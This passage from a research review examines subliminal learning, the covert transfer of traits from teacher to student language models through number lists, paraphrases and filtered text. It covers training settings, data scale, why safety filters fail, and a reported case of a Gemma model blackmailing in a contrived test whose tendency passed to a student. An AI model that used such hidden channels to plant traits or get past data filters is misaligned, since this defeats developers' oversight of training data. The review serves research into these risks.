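*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why the push is so poorly aligned at first. In its simplified setup, a known vector Δ steers the teacher, and the student trains only a vector of its own. The student's first step then points along FΔ, where F is a matrix that measures how strongly each direction affects the predicted numbers. FΔ has the same form as JᵀHJδ in the one-step theorem. Parts of Δ that have little effect on the numbers therefore barely appear in the first step, even if they matter a great deal for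 the trait.

Repeated steps correct this distortion. If a direction has sensitivity λ and the learning rate is η, then after k steps the student has recovered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

of the teacher's component in that direction. With η = 0.5, a direction with λ = 1 is 99.9% recovered after ten steps. One with λ = 0.01 is only 5% recovered by then, but reaches 99% after 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues observed this order in Qwen2.5-7B, where the student recovered the sensitive directions first and the others much later. A student that trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. With sampled tokens, the student did worse, because the same repeated steps also amplify random errors in the data.

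A LoRA student has a further difficulty, which Blank and colleagues believe is why the choice of optimiser matters. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient g. Adam, the usual adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients:

plain gradient descent: change = −ηg

Adam: change = −ηm / √s

where m is a running average of the gradient and s is a running average of its square. If one weight has a steady gradient of 100 and another has a steady gradient of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 1,000 times as far. Adam moves both by about the same amount.

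Blank and colleagues found that a small share of LoRA weights had very large gradients. Under plain gradient descent, these weights dominated the update, outweighing the small, consistent push along v_teacher spread across the rest. The student learned to predict the numbers but did not acquire the trait. To test whether the large gradients were the problem, the researchers froze the 10% of weights whose updates Adam scaled down most and scaled the updates to all the others equally. The student then acquired the trait, even though the scaling no longer adapted to each weight. The researchers say they have no principled explanation for why adaptive scaling is needed.

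Their stronger statement, that language models need an adaptive optimiser for subliminal learning, does not hold in general. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer from prompted teachers in Qwen2.5-7B with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and with plain gradient descent, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer from steered teachers with plain gradient descent, but in Qwen they needed a learning rate 1,500 times as high as for Adam. Feng, Springer and colleagues found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that plain gradient descent also works given enough data. Adam therefore makes transfer much easier to get, and a failure with plain gradient descent may only mean that the learning rate or the amount of data was wrong.

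### Do students of prompted teachers really copy a vector?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes that students imitate steering vectors when the teacher is steered but not when it is prompted. Prompted teachers are the standard case, so this appears to directly contradict Blank and colleagues.

The experiments used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 30,000 lists of numbers from each teacher. To make a cat vector, the researchers gave the model a "Tell me about" prompt for cats, recorded the activations at the start of its reply, and subtracted the average for 55 animals. They steered one group of teachers with this vector at a single layer and gave another group a cat-loving system prompt. They then measured how training had shifted each student's activations on ordinary lists of numbers. In the steered teacher's student, the shift's similarity to the cat vector peaked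 sharply at exactly the layer where the researchers had added the vector to the teacher. The prompted teacher's student showed no such peak, although it had acquired at least as strong a preference for cats.

This finding is compatible with the results of Blank and colleagues, because the two groups compared their students with different vectors. The cat vector here represents a model starting to talk about cats, while v_teacher represents the effect of a cat-loving prompt on a model about to write numbers. A student could match v_teacher closely while matching the cat vector only weakly.

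The groups also measured at different tokens. Blank and colleagues looked at the prompt and the marker before the reply, while the other study averaged over the numbers in the reply. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student kept most of its preference when they switched on its LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in its default system prompt, and largely lost it when they switched the correction on everywhere except that word. If Gemma and Llama students work similarly, the numbers in the reply are a poor place to look for the vector.

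The study's other experiment is harder to reconcile with the vector account. The researchers froze the model and trained only a single vector at one layer on the teachers' numbers. This vector produced a stronger preference than full LoRA training when the numbers came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. In preliminary experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt also failed to recover a vector from prompted teachers' numbers, although their method could adjust which layers it used. By contrast, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that its method, which searches for a prompt that would explain the teacher's numbers, was much less reliable when the teacher had been steered. The numbers therefore seem to depend on how the teacher got its trait as well as on the trait itself.

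One possible explanation is that a prompt affects the numbers much more than v_teacher does. Blank and colleagues' vector accounted for only about a third of the prompt's effect. A student that can train only one vector might do better by fitting the rest of the effect, and end up with a direction that predicts the numbers but has nothing to do with cats. A LoRA student is flexible enough to fit both. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

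There is also independent evidence that students of prompted teachers acquire a meaningful vector. Using Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* averaged each student's change in activations over text tokens and added the result to the base model's activations at every token. This moved the model's representations of unrelated images towards the trait by 211% of the student's own shift. When the altered model supplied the text input for an image generator, the share of pictures showing cats rose by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students themselves.

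The same vectors also pointed towards the names of the traits. Among 30 possible answers, the correct one ranked first for 23 of 30 students. Among 12,688 English words, however, generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest until the researchers subtracted the vectors of other students. Much of what a prompted teacher's student learns seems to be common to all such students, and this can hide the part specific to cats. *Non-Semantic Distillation* did not subtract the common part from its students' shifts, which may be another reason it found so little resemblance.

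The two groups' measurements are compatible, but their general conclusions conflict. The claim that students of prompted teachers do not imitate steering vectors is too broad, given the effects of adding and removing such vectors in Qwen and Gemma 3. The claim that subliminal learning is simply steering vector distillation is also too strong for prompted teachers, because training only a vector on those teachers' numbers failed in both studies that tried it. The two groups worked mostly with different models, and neither compared its students with the other's vector.

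## Training settings that make transfer appear or vanish

In June 2026, two groups reported that students acquired a teacher's preference when trained with LoRA but not when all their weights were trained. Blank and colleagues took this as a clue to how students learn a steering vector. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. If Nief and colleagues are right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights have little reason to worry about subliminal learning, and much of the research concerns a quirk of one training method.

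### How transfer changes with LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment in Qwen2.5-7B at ten ranks from 1 to 512, and with full fine-tuning. Students made three passes over 10,000 lists, with the same learning rate at every rank. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal at some of those ranks.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
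| Original model | 9.5 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 21.1 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 46.3 | 35.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 37.1 | 71.9 |
| 256 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

As rank increases, the rate for each animal broadly rises and then falls, peaking at rank 8 for cats, 32 for wolves, 64 for owls and 128 for eagles. The original study used only rank 8, which helps explain why it found so few transferable animals in Qwen. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Training also made some students name the teacher's animal much less often than the original model did, such as 1.0% of the time for wolves at rank 2.

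Nief and colleagues suggest that the best rank depends on how confident the models are at the divergence tokens. A low rank may be enough to learn the difference if the teacher gives a high probability to one digit and the student to another, but the student may need a higher rank if both spread their probability over several digits. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while the preference for eagles transferred best when the teacher sampled at a higher temperature. This pattern is compatible with their suggestion, which they did not test directly.

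### The system prompt has to match

Qwen has a default system prompt: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The students in the table had this prompt in both training and testing. When the researchers removed it at test time, the rank-32 student of the wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 12.9% of answers instead of 50.4%. Without the prompt, the rate stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank from 2 to 256, so the students showed almost none of the preference for wolves they had learned.

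The choice of prompt also matters when it is the same in training and testing. These are the percentages at rank 8:

| Prompt in training and testing | Cat | Owl | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 39.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| The same, naming ChatGPT and OpenAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 5.6 |
| The same, naming Claude and Anthropic | 0.7 | 15.7 | 65.6 | 9.2 |
| "You are helpful." | 0.9 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
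| A paragraph of nonsense | 1.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 | 39.6 |

Some of this variation does not come from the teacher, because the prompt alone can change which animal a model names. This effect can hardly explain the 97.9% for wolves, since the same students named the wolf in only 0.9% of answers under Qwen's default prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts naming an entity, such as ChatGPT, usually work better than prompts that do not. The nonsense paragraph is an exception for owls and eagles, and the results give no way to predict which name will work best for which animal.

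A trait can still appear when the prompt is in a different place at test time. Moving Qwen's default text from the system prompt to the start of the user's message raised the owl rate at rank 8 from 10.9% to 46.0%. A developer who tests a model under a single prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

### Finding the tokens where the student stores the change

A LoRA correction is separate from the frozen weights, so researchers can switch it on for some tokens and off for others while the model reads a prompt. Nief and colleagues used this to trace most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. They then narrowed it down to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, in the first half of the network's layers. The preference returned when they switched on the correction only in those parts and only at "Qwen", but not when they switched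 it on everywhere else.

They also copied activations from a student reading the Qwen prompt into the original model reading the ChatGPT prompt. Copying the output of those early feed-forward parts made the original model name the teacher's animal. This worked at many positions in the text but failed at the last token before the reply. The researchers infer that the model's attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, have to process the signal before it can affect the answer.

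These results help explain why the prompt matters so much. Every training example contained the word "Qwen", so the student could learn a change tied to that word that helped it predict the teacher's numbers. The change then takes effect whenever the word appears, even if the question is about animals. A change tied to a token that is always present acts much like a constant steering vector.

Transfer can occur even when the system prompt is empty. The change in the student is then tied to the chat format's markers, which appear in every conversation. When the researchers trained and tested students without those markers, the transfer disappeared.

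### Tuning the learning rate at each rank

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that the rise and fall of transfer with rank came from using the same learning rate at every rank. A likely reason is the way LoRA computes the weights, W = W0 + (α/r)BA. Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, so the scaling factor α/r was always 1. The product BA is a sum of r terms, and Adam changes the entries in each term by about the same amount per step. BA therefore tends to grow more slowly at rank 2 than at rank 256, and the low-rank students may not have changed enough to acquire the preference.

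Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. They excluded rates that made the student's writing incoherent and kept the one that produced the strongest trait. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. Transfer fell steadily between rank 1 and rank 256 for all four animals. The weak transfer at low ranks in the earlier study was therefore due to its learning rate, but transfer at high ranks remains weak even after tuning for datasets of about this size.

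Choosing the learning rate that produces the strongest trait is a fair way to test whether a given rank can transmit it. But developers choose learning rates for other reasons, so these figures are closer to a maximum than to what ordinary training would produce.

### More data and tighter restrictions

More data also strengthened transfer at high ranks. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can transmit the preference too, but needs orders of magnitude more lists than rank-2 LoRA. In their preliminary experiments, fully fine-tuned students approached the LoRA students' level of transfer only as the dataset grew towards a million lists. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new lists, so extra training steps alone do not explain the gain.

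Other researchers have also found that transfer depends on the amount of data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, training students on 10,000 lists shifted their representations of unrelated images an average of 0.81% of the way towards their representations of images of the teacher's trait. With 100,000 lists, the shift was 5.44%. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that larger independent datasets also made the transferred trait more exact. With less data, students often moved towards a broader or more common answer instead.

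Feng and colleagues think a low rank helps because it regularises the model, restricting how freely it can fit its training data. If so, other restrictions should also help. They tested this with rank-256 students, which barely acquired a preference for cats from 10,000 lists. Adding a penalty that kept the entries of the LoRA matrices small made transfer at least about as strong as in an ordinary rank-8 student.

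A different kind of restriction had the same effect on students trained on preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its original behaviour. Raising β strengthened transfer, and there was none when β was small. This is surprising because developers use such restrictions to limit unintended changes. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a comparable penalty kept a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour from misbehaving more widely.

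The researchers' tentative explanation is that regularisation favours simple solutions. A student can fit the teacher's numbers by learning many small adjustments to particular digits, or by learning the one preference that affected all of them. A restricted student has less room for the many adjustments. The researchers suspect that a more complex trait would transfer best under a looser restriction.

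It is less clear how rank affects transfer through selected preference pairs. In the group's preliminary experiments with a small OLMo model and a preference for owls, transfer grew with rank, the reverse of the trend for number lists. In the later paper, which covered several datasets and selection thresholds, transfer fell with rank in some cases and stayed roughly flat in others. Wherever the trait transferred, low-rank students acquired more of it than fully fine-tuned ones.

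### What happens under full fine-tuning

Blank and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 3 7B on numbers generated by prompted teachers. None of the models showed the teacher's preference more than they had before training.

With steered teachers, however, fully fine-tuned students took on traits from the teachers' numbers, though less often than rank-8 students. Their activations also shifted towards the teacher's vector, with a cosine above 0.3 for every trait, compared with more than 0.5 under LoRA. These students picked up a style of speech from lists of numbers, which fits the usual definition of subliminal learning, although Blank and colleagues write that it occurs only under low-rank training. The difference between steered and prompted teachers may partly reflect the amount of data, because each steered teacher wrote 100,000 lists, ten times as many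 as each prompted teacher in the main experiments.

The choice of test can also hide transfer. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. Counting only one-word answers would miss this transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, LoRA students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favourite animal, but gave the owl a higher probability than the original model did.

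### Bringing out transfer in models that had shown none

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* provides evidence that when a student fails to acquire a trait, the cause is often the student's training rather than the absence of the trait from the teacher's numbers. The researchers trained rank-8 students from four base models, with 10,000 number lists for each animal, ten passes over the data and a tuned learning rate. Students made from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. But the researchers' method for recovering a teacher's prompt from its data found prompts that named the right animal, so the lists did contain the trait.

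A student of a prompted teacher has to reproduce the effect of a system prompt it never sees. The researchers suspected that the usual method of applying LoRA to the attention and feed-forward layers is poorly suited to this, so they tried two alternatives.

One approach was to add 16 tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. The tokens were either random vocabulary or emojis unrelated to animals or numbers. They carry no useful meaning, but they give the student more fixed positions at which to store a change. This fits what Nief and colleagues found at the word "Qwen".

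The other was to train only the embedding matrix, which converts each token into the list of activations that enters the first layer. This lets the student directly change how it represents the words of its system prompt. As a control, the researchers trained only the output layer's matrix, which has the same shape.

Training the embedding matrix and using the longer prompt both strengthened transfer, and both produced it in the two Llama models. Training the embedding matrix worked better than either the usual recipe or the control. The longer prompt helped across a range of learning rates, so better tuning alone does not explain its effect. Nief and colleagues therefore saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 because of the combination of model and training method, not because the model was immune.

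The embedding result is especially relevant to the claim about LoRA because this training does not use LoRA. It updates the embedding matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than 500 million entries, without limiting the rank of the change. The training is still very different from full fine-tuning, since the rest of the network stays frozen and the examples affect only the entries for tokens they contain.

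### Why students need so much data

A small dataset might fail to transfer a trait because it contains too little information about the trait, or because that information is obscured when each number is drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. In the steered-teacher experiments of Chen and colleagues, random sampling was the obstacle. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities needed only a few hundred lists to recover its vector, while those trained only on the sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

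At first this looked inconsistent with the gradients, which, given enough data, pointed in almost the same direction for both kinds of student at the start of training. Chen and colleagues explain that the sampling errors had not fully averaged out and a small error remained. The student needs many steps to learn the directions that barely affect the numbers, and those steps also amplify the error.

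If δ is the teacher's component in a direction with sensitivity λ, η is the learning rate and N is the number of training tokens, the student's expected squared error after k steps is roughly

(1 − ηλ)^(2k) δ² + [1 − (1 − ηλ)^k]² / (Nλ)

The left-hand term is the part of the teacher's vector that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The right-hand term is the amplified sampling error, which grows towards 1/(Nλ).

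For an insensitive direction with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, a student that learns nothing about the direction has an error of 0.04. Training to the end on 1,000 tokens raises the error to 0.1. Training to the end on 10,000 tokens lowers it to 0.01, because the additional data reduce the sampling error.

The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues trained students on numbers from a Qwen teacher steered towards cats. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 updates. By 1,000 updates it had risen to 2.76, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing scores 1. Each time the researchers doubled the data, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates.

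Collecting new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, which suggests that fresh samples matter more than varied prompts. This may be why repeated passes over one dataset help less than new data, since each pass contains the same sampling error. The theory may also explain some differences between models. More of each teacher's vector lay in insensitive directions in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen, and Gemma students recovered less of it.

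Chen and colleagues did not test prompted teachers, LoRA or full fine-tuning, so applying their theory to the effect of rank is speculative. It is plausible, though, because a fully fine-tuned student has many more ways to fit sampling errors, and a low rank or a penalty would remove some of them. Another possible explanation is that restricted students find simpler solutions. Fully fine-tuning a student on the teacher's full probabilities for 10,000 lists could help to distinguish the two. The student should now acquire the preference if sampling error is the main obstacle, but it should still fail if the problem is that an unrestricted student finds a more complicated solution.

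### What "artefact" can mean

Subliminal learning occurs without LoRA, so it is not an artefact of LoRA in the strict sense of something the method of study creates. It occurs when researchers train only the embedding matrix, and when they fully fine-tune a model on numbers from a steered teacher. Tang and colleagues found it in small Pythia models after training every weight, and the digit-recognition experiments do not use LoRA either. The curve that rises and then falls with LoRA rank is closer to an artefact, because it came from using one learning rate for every rank.

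Nief and colleagues have a much stronger case if "artefact" means that an effect depends on incidental choices. With 10,000 lists and rank 8, replacing one company's name and model with another's in the system prompt cut the cat rate from 39% to under 1% and raised the wolf rate from 21% to 98%. They call subliminal learning "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission", which fairly describes animal preferences in small open-weight models. An attacker could not rely on transfer without knowing how the student would be trained, but developers could not assume it was absent either, since the settings that suppress one preference may strengthen another.

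Even if transfer occurred only with LoRA, it would matter to some developers, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. For companies that train every weight of a large model, the evidence is mixed. Full fine-tuning weakens transfer considerably, but additional unique data strengthens it, and these companies can use far more than 10,000 examples. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* describes its experiments as controlled probes that do not fully reproduce industrial distillation, and the other work on these settings does not fully reproduce it either.

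In a convincing test, researchers would fully fine-tune a large model on a million or more different outputs from a teacher with the same base model, using a learning rate chosen for performance on the intended task. They would train a second student on a neutral teacher's outputs and test both students with several system prompts. They would measure the trait's probability and check for the trait in both direct answers and everyday writing. If the trait did not appear, they would also need to show that a low-rank student could acquire it from the same data, because the teacher's outputs might not have carried it.

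## Transfer through ordinary text and between different models

Developers usually fine-tune models on answers, explanations and stories rather than lists of random numbers, so the practical importance of covert transfer depends largely on whether it also happens through prose. Prose is harder to study because text from a teacher model that prefers dolphins can contain hints of that preference that a filter misses. Any transfer could then be subtle generalisation from those hints rather than subliminal learning.

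### Paraphrases that keep the original meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried to remove the hints by fixing the meaning of the teacher's text so that only the wording could vary. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 plain sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A neutral teacher with no system prompt paraphrased the same sentences.

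A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded refusals, added comments and any paraphrase containing a word from a list for the relevant animal. The list for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". A different judge model rescored samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only 1 to 2% of those the first judge had accepted.

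Each student, also a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher, and the difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The difference was only 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6-point difference for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then tried text that contradicted the trait. Teachers that preferred dolphins or eagles paraphrased 1,000 sentences attacking that animal, one of which called dolphins "vicious bullies". The preference still passed to the students, with gains of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks named the dolphin in 34.4% of answers and the eagle in 13.5%, close to the original model's 31.8% and 14.0%, so repeated mention of the animals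 does not explain the gains.

Teachers did sometimes soften an insult. In one accepted paraphrase, dolphins "competing violently" for mates became dolphins "passionately vying" for them. But a judge told to look for such changes, followed by manual inspection, found only seven softened or reversed sentences in the dolphin sample and two in the eagle sample, at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. Paraphrasing also seems to put little pressure on a student's own preferences, since the neutral teacher's students did not turn against either animal after training on thousands of insults. But Gisler and colleagues suggest that hostile text might block transfer in a task that asks for opinions.

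The neutral teacher is a weak control because it had no system prompt, while the other teachers were told to imbue their answers with love for the animal. That instruction could have made their wording generally warmer. The dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Some words will differ this much by chance, but a warmer style might make a student more likely to name the dolphin, already the model's favourite. Testing the students of eagle-loving teachers on dolphins, and the reverse, would show how specific the effect is. The reported error bars also reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, and no human systematically checked the paraphrases.

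Both models always had the same base model, so the experiment cannot show how the preference passed from teacher to student. It could have passed through traces in the wording that affect only GPT-4.1 nano, or through a faint difference in tone that would also affect other models.

### Two scores for a single response

Shah and colleagues looked for a measurable difference between subliminal learning and subtle generalisation by scoring each training example in two ways. One score adapts logit-linear selection to a single response, with no rejected alternative to compare it with. For a prompt p, a response r of n tokens and a system prompt s that describes the trait, the score is

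(1/n) Σ_t [ log P(r_t | p, s, r_<t) − log P(r_t | p, r_<t) ]

The score is the average amount by which the trait prompt raises each token's log-probability. If a list of 30 tokens has a log-probability of −60 with the owl prompt and −63 without it, the score is 0.1, so the prompt makes a typical token about 10% more probable. The score captures any effect of the prompt on the model's probabilities, whether or not that effect is meaningful to a reader.

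The other score uses a persona vector, a direction that researchers compute from pairs of contrasting answers. For a love of cats, one answer to "What's your favorite animal?" might be "Cat." and the other might deny having a favourite. If a(x, y) is the model's activations at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of answer y to question x, then

v = average of [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

projection = v · a(p, r)

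where y expresses the trait and y′ does not. A high projection means that the model's activations on the response resemble those on answers that express the trait openly. It is therefore a rough measure of whether the response has something to do with the trait's meaning.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and 19 animals. Teachers wrote lists of numbers and, separately, answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model removed mentions of the animals from the answers in three passes. The researchers ranked the examples by score, then trained students on the top 10,000, the bottom 10,000 or a random 10,000.

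The number lists that scored highest on probability produced stronger transfer than random lists, and the lowest-scoring lists produced almost none for most animals. Selection also produced transfer for elephants and dogs, where earlier work had failed. Ranking by persona vector did not reliably affect transfer through number lists, but it did predict transfer through text. The probability score also worked for text, and further experiments with Gemma and OLMo models confirmed this.

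The researchers also tested different models as teacher and student. The table shows whether training on high-scoring examples strengthened transfer.

| Carrier and models | Probability score | Persona-vector projection |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, same base model | Yes | No reliable effect |
| Text, same base model | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers, different models | No | Not reported |
| Text, different models | Yes | Yes |

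The results between different models for the probability score come from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and a Qwen2.5-3B student. The text result also held for a Gemma teacher and an OLMo student with either score.

Shah and colleagues conclude that subtle generalisation is distinct from subliminal learning. In ordinary text, the most influential examples lie along a direction the model also uses when it openly expresses the trait. Models trained on similar human writing should share many associations between text and the trait, so examples chosen with one model can also influence another. In number data, the influential examples stand out only in the teacher's own probabilities, and choosing them did not help with a different student. This is what one would expect if the connection between the numbers and the trait is an accident of one model's weights. Blank and colleagues give the same explanation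 for why one model's vector does not help another.

The result for numbers between different models is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. If number lists cannot pass a preference from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B at all, no way of choosing lists could strengthen the transfer. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the result as a null result, not as proof that selection never works between models. This is plausible, since Blank and colleagues found essentially no transfer of a cat preference from Qwen2.5-7B to other sizes of Qwen. Shah and colleagues propose repeating the test with Gemma and Qwen, a pair for which Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found some transfer through numbers.

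The persona vector may also fail on numbers because of where the researchers measured it. They built it from ordinary answers and compared it with activations averaged over the numbers, whereas Blank and colleagues measured theirs just before the reply. A direction related to the trait could therefore matter for numbers too, even if this projection does not detect it.

### Numbers between model families

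With enough data, training on number lists can apparently transfer a preference to a different model family, though weakly. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B students on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57 to 80% of answers. The Llama students did so in a few per cent, but Llama had not named the cat once in 1,000 answers before training. A smaller experiment with 200,000 lists, repeated with two random seeds, showed the same gap. Feng and colleagues compared the Llama students with Llama before training, not with students of a neutral teacher, so general drift could account for part of the increase. Still, the result suggests that the usual experiments with 10,000 lists are too small to rule out transfer between families.

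The strength of transfer can also change when the teacher and student swap roles. Tang and colleagues took versions of Pythia-160M saved at 13 points in its original training and used each as a teacher for every other. The version saved after 85,000 steps learned little from any teacher. But when it was the teacher, its numbers gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave a student made from the same version.

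Across 13 such grids, a simple formula explained about 95 to 98% of the variation. It multiplied a teacher factor by a student factor and corrected for how close the two versions were in training. A model's ability to pass on a preference therefore seems partly separate from its ability to acquire one. A developer who finds no transfer between two copies of a model can't conclude that the model's outputs are safe for other models, although transfer between unrelated models is usually weak.

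### Text between model families

Sentiment has passed between model families through ordinary text, even after content filtering. Faint cues in the wording seem to explain at least part of this. Feng and colleagues searched filtered answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism for words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence". About one answer in 200 contained such a word. A different judge model, given the original judging instructions, rejected about half of a sample of those answers, compared with 2% of the others. In a single low-rank training run, students trained on text filtered by the new judge named Catholicism about half as often. A better judge could therefore find some of the signal, as the definition of subtle generalisation implies, but much of the effect remained.

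Traits that arose in ordinary development, rather than being planted by researchers, can also pass between model families. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Conmy collected its answers to 20,000 varied prompts, removed every example in which a judge model found even slight negative emotion, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the rest. The student expressed more distress than one trained on answers from a Llama model, though its distress was much milder than Gemma's. When Conmy repeated the judging several times and removed every flagged example, this discarded about twice as much data but lowered the student's average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

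One possible explanation is that the student had learned to identify itself as Gemma and had learned in earlier training that Gemma is prone to distress. Conmy tested this by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress.

A second trait was a tendency to deny documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of such facts in a test. A Llama 3.2 3B student denied about 35%, up from 1% before training, even though a classifier had removed every training example it flagged as sensitive. It flagged only four of the 20,000 examples, so almost the whole effect must have come from answers on other subjects. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political material may be responsible.

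The effect also depended on the student model. In a contrived test that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone, Gemma 4 31B did so almost every time. Training on Gemma's answers raised the blackmail rate in a Nemotron model from about 5% to 26%, but had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The reason is unclear, since both students understood the test well enough to engage with it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has encountered the same problem with its own models. The team's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits that a fine-tuned Gemini model has and other models do not: negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. It reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly and considers seven possible reasons. Conmy does not identify the mechanism either. The difference in model family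 makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation but does not show which features of the answers the students learned from.

### One way of learning or two

Subliminal learning and subtle generalisation may work in the same way during training, with many weak effects adding up, as they do in logit-linear selection. The difference would be that the weak effects of prose push many models towards the trait, while those of numbers usually do so only in models that share the teacher's weights.

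Feng and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that restricting the student's training strengthens transfer through filtered answers, as it does with numbers and selected preference pairs. The experiments by Shah and colleagues are therefore better evidence for two kinds of signal than for two ways of learning. The kind of signal still matters in practice, because it affects which inspectors can find the signal and which students are likely to respond to it.

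The paraphrases are a useful test case because their wording may contain both kinds of signal. To help show which kind matters, researchers could train a student from another model family on the same paraphrases and check whether the paraphrases' persona-vector projections predict transfer. The study by Gisler and colleagues includes neither test.

### When the teacher writes none of the text

Schrodi and colleagues consider transfer unsurprising when a student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, but puzzling when it trains on sampled tokens. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a harder task than naming a favourite animal. The models had to predict the four numbers produced by a small neural network with random weights. Accuracy was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained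 on its probabilities for unrelated material scored 0.38, while a student trained on its sampled tokens scored 0.00, although it still learned to answer with four numbers separated by commas.

On-policy distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities, but on text that the student writes. Shah and colleagues tested whether a teacher could pass on a habit of answering English questions in another language this way. They instructed the teacher to answer only in that language, for example Hindi. Before training the student to match the teacher's probabilities, they set the probability of every token in Hindi script to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. The direct effect of this training is to make Hindi-script tokens less likely, because their target probability is zero.

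Even so, some students began to answer new English questions in Hindi. The researchers counted an answer as being in the target language if at least 30% of its characters were in that language's script, and averaged the results over three training runs. Students whose teachers had no language instruction never gave such an answer.

The choice of prompts made a large difference. A model that begins an answer in Hindi will usually continue in Hindi, so Shah and colleagues scored 5,000 English prompts by how strongly the instruction turned the teacher away from an English first token. They compared the 50 highest-scoring prompts with 50 random ones.

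| Teacher and student | Language | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | Hindi | 83% | 44% |
| Qwen 14B to Qwen 7B | Chinese | 25% | 9% |

The 50 prompts with the weakest effect produced no transfer in any setting. When teacher and student were the same model, random prompts often worked as well as selected ones. The researchers suggest that almost any prompt carries the signal in that case, because the system prompt is the only difference between teacher and student. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, since the paper's appendix gives 27% versus 4% for the Qwen pair.

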